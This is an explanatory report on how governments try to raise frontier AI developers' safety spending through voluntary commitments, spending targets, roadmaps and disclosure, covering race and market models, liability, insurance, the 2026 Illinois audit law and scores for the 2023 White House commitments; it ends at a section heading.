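# Voluntary commitments and government roadmaps for spending on frontier AI safety

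## What safety spending is, and how governments try to raise it without a law

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They spend some of their money on making those models less likely to cause serious harm, and governments have often tried to increase that share without passing a law. Since 2023 governments have negotiated public pledges with the companies, endorsed spending targets, published lists of research they want done, and made the companies' conduct easier for outsiders to see.

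It is hard to tell whether this works. A company can keep a promise without spending anything extra if it promised only what it already planned to do. It can also spend more on safety for reasons unrelated to any promise. There are therefore three separate questions: whether companies kept their promises, whether the promises changed what they did, and whether safety spending rose. Evidence on one of these questions seldom settles another.

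### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer uses to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some of it goes to alignment research, which looks for ways to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Some goes to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as checking whether a new model can break into computer networks. Safety spending also covers security, especially protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and use to run the model. It also includes monitoring what models do once people are using them.

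Anthropic gave an example of such spending on 30 November 2026, when it put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Reassigning engineers to safety work raises safety spending even if the total payroll stays the same.

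People disagree about what counts as AI safety, partly because they disagree about which harms it should cover. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in April 2024 on a count of AI safety papers by Georgetown University researchers. By then the term had widened from threats to human survival to include problems such as bias, which some people in the field criticised and others welcomed. The Georgetown researchers used the wide definition and still had to judge which papers experts would consider relevant.

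Overlap causes more trouble, because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If a customer asks about cancellation terms and the chatbot offers legal advice it is not qualified to give, the agency's reputation suffers. Extra training that prevents this makes the chatbot safer, but it also makes agencies willing to pay more for the chatbot, so the developer might have done the same training without considering safety. The cost could be counted as either safety spending or product development. Security spending can overlap in the same way, since Anthropic's restricted clusters protect dangerous models from thieves and the company's methods from competitors.

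Semafor's reporter expected companies to answer the Georgetown count by saying that they build safety into their ordinary work, and also noted the claim that researchers must build advanced AI before they can learn to protect against it. Both points have some merit. But if a developer may count all its research as safety research on those grounds, the category no longer separates safety work from anything else. Counting only teams with "safety" in their name, however, misses real safety work.

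### Three uses for the same chips

Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models, is Anthropic's largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. The Indian Express reported these figures in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, citing the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

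A developer can use its compute to serve customers, do capability research or do safety research, as Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Serving customers means running finished models that answer their questions and write their code, while capability research aims to produce more capable models. All three uses run on the same chips, so each takes compute from the others. Gan's worked scenario starts with 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Gan assumed these shares and did not estimate them from any company's accounts.

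A company can get more compute for safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. Serving customers less reduces sales now but doesn't delay the next model. Using research compute instead delays the next model, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it but makes customers wait longer.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of how one company divides its compute spending. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Safety research is presumably part of that 66 percent. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, but it tells investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could have rented out any chip it reserves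 for research.

Knowing which models a company has released does not help much either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over slightly later periods, they put the figure at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the public never sees. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but has more difficulty telling safety research from capability research.

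### Why a developer may spend too little

Developers have selfish reasons to care about safety. Customers dislike models that embarrass them, and a bad accident may bring regulation. Economists doubt that these reasons are strong enough, because a developer does not bear all the harm from an accident, does not keep all the benefit of its safety work, and loses time to rivals while doing that work.

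According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, for example, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

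The gap remains for disasters that would ruin the developers along with everyone else. Economists describe this risk as a hazard, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no disaster has happened already. Suppose that three equal companies can each raise the hazard by working faster. A disaster would destroy all three businesses, but each company weighs only the loss of its own, about a third of the industry's total loss. None of them has a commercial reason to count the public's losses.

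Ordinary errors produce a milder version of the problem. Tsoy finds that a developer selling its model to several competing firms may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value its safety work creates. Competition generally leads the firms that buy the model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis, though, and a traveller comparing two travel agencies cannot penalise either one for a risk that has never materialised.

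Rivals can also use published safety results without paying the company that funded them, though society gains when a safety method spreads. Denain and Wu describe how AI research in general spreads through publications, rumours, study of a competitor's model and training on its output. A follower who learns what works could in principle repeat it for a fraction of the original cost, although the three companies they cover are too few to show how much followers save. A developer that fears a disaster at a rival's laboratory still has a selfish reason to give its methods away, so the free use of results is a stronger argument against funding the research than against publishing it.

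Delaying a release for more testing adds another cost, because the developer may lose market share to less cautious competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this risk. Mathur reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week postponement substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

In economics, an equilibrium is a situation in which no company would gain by changing its plan while the others keep to theirs. Companies can all dislike the equilibrium they are in, because each would prefer that everyone took longer over safety but none wants to be the only one that does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes competition between frontier developers in much these terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of the developers' employees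 made a similar point in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", writing that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). However, racing may not be the only stable outcome. In a formal model of two companies, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard.

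Delaying a release may also hurt developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had postponed its next model, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is one company on one day, and a share price is a poor guide to who will lead the market a year later. A month earlier, however, Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

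### Steering without a law

A government could require more safety spending by law, but politics in the United States have made that difficult. President Trump's administration cancelled an earlier requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argued that policymakers had little to gain from safety measures while public attention was elsewhere. The public has since started paying attention. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cited a finding that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. He still expected a strong stand-alone law to be hard to pass, since overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Political institutions are also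 slow, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

Without a law, governments still have several softer instruments, including voluntary commitments. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A promise that covers tests or disclosures but not money can affect safety spending only indirectly.

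A non-binding target is a stated level, such as a share of a budget, that no law requires anyone to reach. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's paper on compute allocation cites both targets. Only OpenAI's was also a voluntary commitment, because the company promised to meet it, while Bengio's group was setting a level for others.

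A roadmap is a published plan that lists research needs or milestones, often with dates, to guide how others invest. A government can publish one without asking any company for a promise. A government that relies on a roadmap is betting that companies and funders would spend more, or spend better, if they agreed on what needs to be done.

Information-based steering means influencing companies by publishing, rating or requiring information, without prescribing how they behave. It can involve a legal duty, as the cancelled American rule on test results did, but such a duty covers only what a company reveals. The company still decides how to behave, knowing that others are watching. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to know more about how far developers have automated their own research. If that automation crossed a danger threshold,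 they want the government to go beyond gathering information and offer companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes further automation safer.

Unlike all of these, binding rules carry legal penalties for companies that break them. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which Felstead cites, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, mitigate risks and report. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026, called that year's voluntary White House pact "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

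Governments can subsidize safety work by paying part of its cost through grants, tax relief or free compute. A company that already had some reason to do the work then does more of it.

With direct public research, the government pays its own scientists or university groups, so it does not need the companies to change their budgets. However, public research budgets are small compared with the companies' spending. The Atlantic Council, in *AI innovation*, puts US federal funding for AI research at around $3.3 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent about 2.7 times as much on compute in six months. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers and the federal one covers AI research of every kind. Even so, the companies already hold most of the money that could pay for safety research, and redirecting a small share of it could outweigh a large public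 programme.

### The cases by date

The main cases are these, together with two older ones from outside AI that allow a comparison:

- 1991: The US Environmental Protection Agency asks companies to cut toxic chemical releases voluntarily.
- September 2014: NATO leaders agree to aim for defence spending of 2 percent of GDP.
- July 2023: Leading American AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
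- July 2023: OpenAI announces its 20 percent compute pledge.
- May 2024: Bengio and colleagues publish their one-third proposal in a scientific journal.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- May 2025: Researchers who met in Singapore publish a consensus on priorities for AI safety research.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier developers release "Pacing the Frontier".
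- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI and chip companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

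## Why a developer would keep a commitment nobody enforces

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment pays no fine, but it may lose customers, employees or the goodwill of legislators. It may also convince its rivals that restraint is pointless. These risks give a developer some reason to keep its word, but they depend on what other people can see. If they see only a published policy, the developer gets the same benefit whether or not it does the work behind it.

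### Customers who pay for safer models

Tsoy models safety investment in a market where a single provider sells several competing firms, such as the travel agencies in the earlier example, access to its AI model. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency adds its own training and decides how much to sell. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, so the provider cares about safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee.

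An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at the model's baseline level of safety, and β measures how quickly training reduces that extra cost. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the number of training examples the agency collects and n is the number from the provider. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help less with one agency's particular problems. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help an agency as much as 100 of its own.

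Each agency wants to train up to the point where one more example costs more than it saves. That point is

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A is how much profit the agency loses as its cost per sale rises. Competition works through A. Suppose one agency's chatbot makes fewer embarrassing mistakes. Its costs fall, it sells more trips, and some of the extra customers come from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing from their moving. So each agency has more reason to invest than a cartel of all the agencies would have.

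Whether agencies aim for more training than is socially optimal depends on how similar their products are, measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four agencies, β set to 1 and a similarity of 0.8, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for 73 percent more training than would maximise the industry's profits and 5 percent more than would maximise welfare. At a similarity of 0.5, it aims for 41 percent more than the industry's optimum but 6 percent less than the welfare optimum. Welfare here means profits plus what consumers gain from the product. It leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so an agency that exceeds the welfare optimum may still be training too little once that harm is counted.

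Adding competitors can also reduce safety training. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two agencies to four lowers each agency's target by about an eighth, because each agency makes fewer sales and so gains less from lowering the cost of each one.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the agencies because it recovers only part of the value of its training through fees. If it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it recovers half. It then collects roughly a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry, if ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still do some training themselves. The agencies would be willing to pay for more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee.

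Even when the provider invests more, the final product may be no safer. As long as the agencies are still training, they cut back by exactly the effective amount the provider adds, so N stays at K. N rises only when the provider's training alone exceeds K. A developer could therefore keep a promise by spending more than it otherwise would, while its customers saved money by training less.

This also determines who should get a subsidy. If the agencies are still training, a subsidy to them makes their products safer, while a subsidy to the provider mostly changes who does the work. Once the provider does all the training, only a subsidy to the provider helps. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of that cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Fines for accidents raise investment without public money, but they reduce the profit from using AI and may slow its adoption.

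Market pressure can hold a developer to a voluntary commitment only if buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two equilibria in industry self-regulation. In one, every firm handles data well because customers can compare firms and would notice a careless one. In the other, every firm handles data badly because customers can't tell the difference, so a careful firm gains nothing. If firms copy their visibly successful peers, an industry can move from the bad equilibrium to the good one once enough of them comply, which favours starting with the most prominent companies.

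Customer demand is probably a good reason to expect developers to make chatbots polite and reliable, but not to expect them to research risks that customers haven't encountered. A business can try several chatbots to see which give bad legal advice. It can't find out that way how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, and most of that harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

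### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a developer pay for harm to people who are not its customers, if they can trace the harm to the developer and prove it in court. But a company can lose only what it owns, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk.

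Insurance can make a company less careful, because it has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. They can charge riskier companies more, inspect clients, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards. Insurers in some industries have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation, but in others they have underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

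Whether an insurer would pay for safety research depends on how much of the benefit it receives. If a $20 million research programme cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, an insurer covering the whole loss would save an average of $30 million a year, recovering the cost within the year. If five insurers shared the risk equally, each would save $6 million a year, so none would fund the work alone if it wanted its money back that year. An insurer whose policies exclude catastrophes would save nothing.

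Trout's proposal follows much the same logic. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, would cover a few large developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form on its own and wants the government to require the cover. The requirement would also rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with the developer. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which did not fund the research.

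The insurance proposal would work best for disasters that are large but survivable. Insurers can go bankrupt too, and one that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to prevent that disaster. The policy would also be hard to price because no frontier developer has yet caused the kind of loss it would cover. A developer that expects the government to rescue it may treat even a well-designed policy as a formality.

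For ordinary accidents, it may not matter much whether the law holds the developer or its customer responsible. Tsoy analyzed a version in which the provider is liable and found that it behaves similarly. Trout also sees less for insurers to correct when products fail their own buyers, because the market already punishes those failures.

### Reputation with the public and with staff

A public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. This matters most to a company that has built its name on safety, as Anthropic found in October 2026, when an AI bill it had drafted leaked. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive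 despite its long reputation for promoting safety. Anthropic evidently responded quickly to public criticism, but rewriting a draft costs much less than moving a research team, so the episode is weak evidence about how criticism affects spending.

A broken promise can hurt a developer's reputation only if outsiders find out about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies write their own commitments, define the risks these address and choose the criteria for success. They also report on themselves, and no outsider verifies the report. They can change a commitment unilaterally, so a developer that expects to miss a target can revise it first, which may bring a few bad headlines but avoids an outright breach.

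AI companies also share a reputation. Trout gives the example of an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Such a disaster would damage public trust in every AI company, including the careful ones. A developer's competitors therefore have a reason to police it, although they may lack the means.

Employees know far more than the public about what a company does. They are also expensive to replace. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. A developer that breaks a safety promise risks losing such people, and their knowledge, to a competitor. That risk alone may lead it to keep the promise, even if customers don't care.

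Signs that staff do care include the joint statement on pacing and Robinson's resignation from OpenAI. But a resignation shows that one person objected, not that the employer then spent more on safety. The people who object most strongly may leave first, which would reduce the pressure from inside the company. Employees who stay have their own pay packages to think about. No single employer could resolve the complaint in the joint statement, because it was about the pressure on companies not to slow down unless others do too.

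### Assurance that rivals will do the same

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model that pressure as a static race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster.

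Among Tsoy's travel agencies, stronger competition can increase investment in safety because safer agencies win customers. Competition has a different effect in a race for AGI, where a company wins by being early and money spent on safety slows it down. Which model fits a frontier developer better depends on the kind of safety, since the same company can have strong reasons to stop its chatbot giving bad advice but very little reason to delay a dangerous model.

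Beyond a certain number of competitors, the companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose that a race of five equal companies has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster, with a loss of 30 for each company, and that otherwise one company wins a prize worth 20. A company that stays in the race can expect 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (1/5) × 20, which is −2.8. If it drops out and the others carry on at the same level of risk, it can expect a larger loss, −6. Dziuda gives this reasoning in an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

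In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. Extra resources can also make the race safer, because companies spend some of them on safety, but above the same critical number of competitors they make it more dangerous. Free compute for developers, which governments might offer as a subsidy for safety, could therefore increase the risk in a crowded industry.

According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's scenario with three companies, when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partway, and under some ways of dividing the commercial prize they need not reinforce its restraint at all. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every company.

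Whether a developer would keep an unenforced commitment depends heavily on how strongly companies want to be first. In Gan's scenario, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses account for only 0.0075 of that threshold, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. If that is right, assurance about rivals would remove most of the reason to race. But Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's share of the threshold is partly a consequence of this choice.

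There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' safety choices depended on both their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour, and that unsafe choices came from players who had fallen behind. These findings came from analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. The game was also short, and the risk fell on the players rather than the public. The results at least suggest that a company that has fallen behind will find it hardest to keep a commitment.

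Some promises are meant to reduce rivalry directly. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. Such a promise would reassure a rival more if someone other than the company decided whether the conditions applied. Developers could also test one another's models, report accidents to one another, pool compute for safety work or agree to pause at a certain level of danger. Any agreement would have to cover speed as well as safety budgets, because companies can partly offset required safety spending by racing faster.

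Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to pause, because such an agreement looks much like one to restrict output, one of the antitrust concerns that Felstead examines. American authorities had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, the year Anthropic asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Fear of a lawsuit may stop companies cooperating even if they would win, and it gives a company that does not want to cooperate a respectable excuse. Companies may not always need a contract to hold back, since Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can sometimes sustain restraint without government intervention.

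### The threat of a law

A government can bind all the companies at once, and the prospect that it will do so gives them an incentive to act voluntarily. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) makes the classic argument. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by reducing what the law would add. Suppose that a strict law would bring campaigners 10 units of safety, and that the campaign would take time and money worth 6 units to them. They will campaign. If the companies first provide slightly more than 4 units voluntarily, the law would add less than 6, so the campaigners no longer have reason to go ahead, and the companies provide a little over 4 units instead of 10.

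The companies in this example make a real effort, and there is supporting evidence in data on toxic chemicals. But they have no reason to do more than it takes to deter the campaigners, which may be very little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials, in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A weak pledge with many signatures may therefore protect an industry better than a demanding pledge from one company.

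Each company would prefer the others to do the work, since preventing a law spares all of them. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have an incentive to take part when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax. A company with low safety costs may also hide them. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argues that substantial voluntary effort signals low costs, which can make the company a target for stringent enforcement if regulation passes anyway.

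Economists disagree about whether self-regulation benefits the public. The 1998 version of the paper by Maxwell and colleagues gives conditions under which it leaves nobody worse off. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, find that the public benefit depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. Voluntary agreements can also exist without much threat of regulation. In the model in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), if an attempt to legislate fails, the regulator can offer companies subsidies to join an agreement.

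AI companies have sometimes openly offered the US government voluntary cooperation in exchange for regulatory relief, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes. If developers keep commitments to avoid regulation, they would likely respond to a serious bill by pointing to their voluntary work and arguing that the bill is unnecessary. Events in Illinois in May 2026 tested this prediction.

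Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. California and New York had already passed similar laws without the audit requirement (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour, and the governor had signed it by 6 July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

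Voluntary commitments did not prevent the Illinois law, and two of the leading developers did not try to prevent it. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House said he would never have introduced it if the federal government had not delayed meaningful protections. President Trump had cancelled a plan for federal vetting of frontier models only days before the final vote. Federal inaction had moved the threat of regulation to the states, whose laws a president cannot veto.

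The companies gave their own explanations in a press article that SoylentNews reposted. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations said that the requirements mirror testing that leading developers already do voluntarily, and that the law sets a baseline for all of them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was promoting similar laws in other states, apparently to avoid complying with many different ones. Both explanations suggest that complying with the law would cost these two companies little. It would cost more for a large competitor that had neglected safety.

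This fits the race model better than simple pre-emption. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. It also fits a version of pre-emption in which companies accept a mild law to head off a strict or inconsistent one. Shaw Local reports that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a de facto national standard. Large companies may also like rules that burden small ones, though the revenue threshold exempts most small companies. The start-ups that complained about the cost of audits seem to have worried mainly about where such rules might lead.

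One bill isn't enough to show which motive mattered most. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed it, and the two supporters didn't agree on every bill. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from both companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would require independent evaluations every four months, whereas the Illinois law requires annual reports. A company's support for a law that matches current practice is weak evidence of how much more it would be willing to spend.

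The Illinois law now requires developers that publish a safety framework to follow it or risk civil penalties from January 2027, although it gives victims no right to sue. Whistleblower protections cover employees who report emerging risks. Most other incentives still reward both real work and good presentation, as the table shows.

| Incentive | Where it rewards real spending | Where it rewards only the appearance |
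|---|---|---|
| Customers | Failures that buyers notice and can compare, such as bad advice | Catastrophic risks that no buyer can test for |
| Liability | Harm that victims can trace, up to the value of the company | Losses larger than the company, or a likely government rescue |
| Insurance | Research that lowers claims, if one insurer carries most of the risk | Insurers that compete on price and accept checklists |
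| Public reputation | Conduct that outsiders can verify | Promises that the company writes, assesses and revises itself |
| Staff pressure | Work that employees can see, while they are willing to leave or speak out | Dissent that ends when the dissenters leave |
| Assurance about rivals | Restraint that binds every competitor and that all can check | Pledges that leave each company free to speed up |
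| Threat of a law | Effort that legislators or auditors examine closely | Modest industry-wide pledges that satisfy voters and officials |

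## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration had no law on frontier AI to enforce, so it asked leading developers to make public promises. In 2026 the Trump administration reached a similar but shorter agreement with fewer companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored every 2023 signatory on what it could document. Nobody has yet had time to do the same for the 2026 agreement. The biggest difference between the two is that the 2026 signatories also agreed to hire outside auditors, whereas the 2023 signatories answered only to themselves.

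### Eight promises in three rounds

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024 after launching Apple Intelligence. The 16 signatories range from developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, to companies that don't develop them, such as Palantir, which sells software to governments and businesses.

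All 16 companies made essentially the same eight promises. They would have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images so people can recognise them, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they would research risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

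The July promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4 or Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to each signatory's own most advanced model, so that the promises would also apply to companies behind the frontier.

The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was preparing an executive order and would continue to pursue bipartisan legislation. President Trump later rescinded the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

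The 2023 commitments mention safety research in two places. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promise on red-teaming includes a commitment to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", with interpretability and resistance to misuse as examples. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the sentence. The promise on societal risks adds a general commitment to "advancing AI safety research". Neither passage gives an amount, a share of the budget or a baseline year. A company that spent $10 million on safety research in 2022 and $5 million in 2024 could fairly claim to have advanced it in both years.

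The promise on model weights comes closer to setting a level of effort. A signatory's programme for detecting insider threats should be consistent with the protection it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This ties the promise to protection the company already pays for, so a company with poor security everywhere could keep it while spending little.

### What the companies could document

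Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question taken from the wording of the pledge. With 16 companies, this gave 480 questions. To answer them, they searched by hand and with an AI search tool for documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. When a question concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

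Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the promises and the uneven detail in what companies publish. A company can probably find a reading of the pledge that suits it, since two people who had studied it closely disagreed this often.

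The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments were even further apart:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
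| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (23% with Palantir's default marks) | 11 (10 with Palantir's default marks) |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

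The paper gives inconsistent figures for model weights. Its headline finding is an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero, but its detailed tables give 23 percent and 10 companies. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks in the tables because it does not develop frontier models. The overall average rounds to 53 percent either way.

Security had the lowest scores on either count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Some of this silence is reasonable, since detailed disclosures could help a thief. But each of the three measures was documented by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. Stability AI's zero is less worrying because the model weights it releases openly don't need protection from theft.

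The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half of the companies had no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The average on the 26 indicators for the other commitments is 47 percent.

Companies scored well on promises that required little of them. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the Institute examine their models before release, when a bad finding could still disrupt a launch.

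### From a sentence in the pledge to a score

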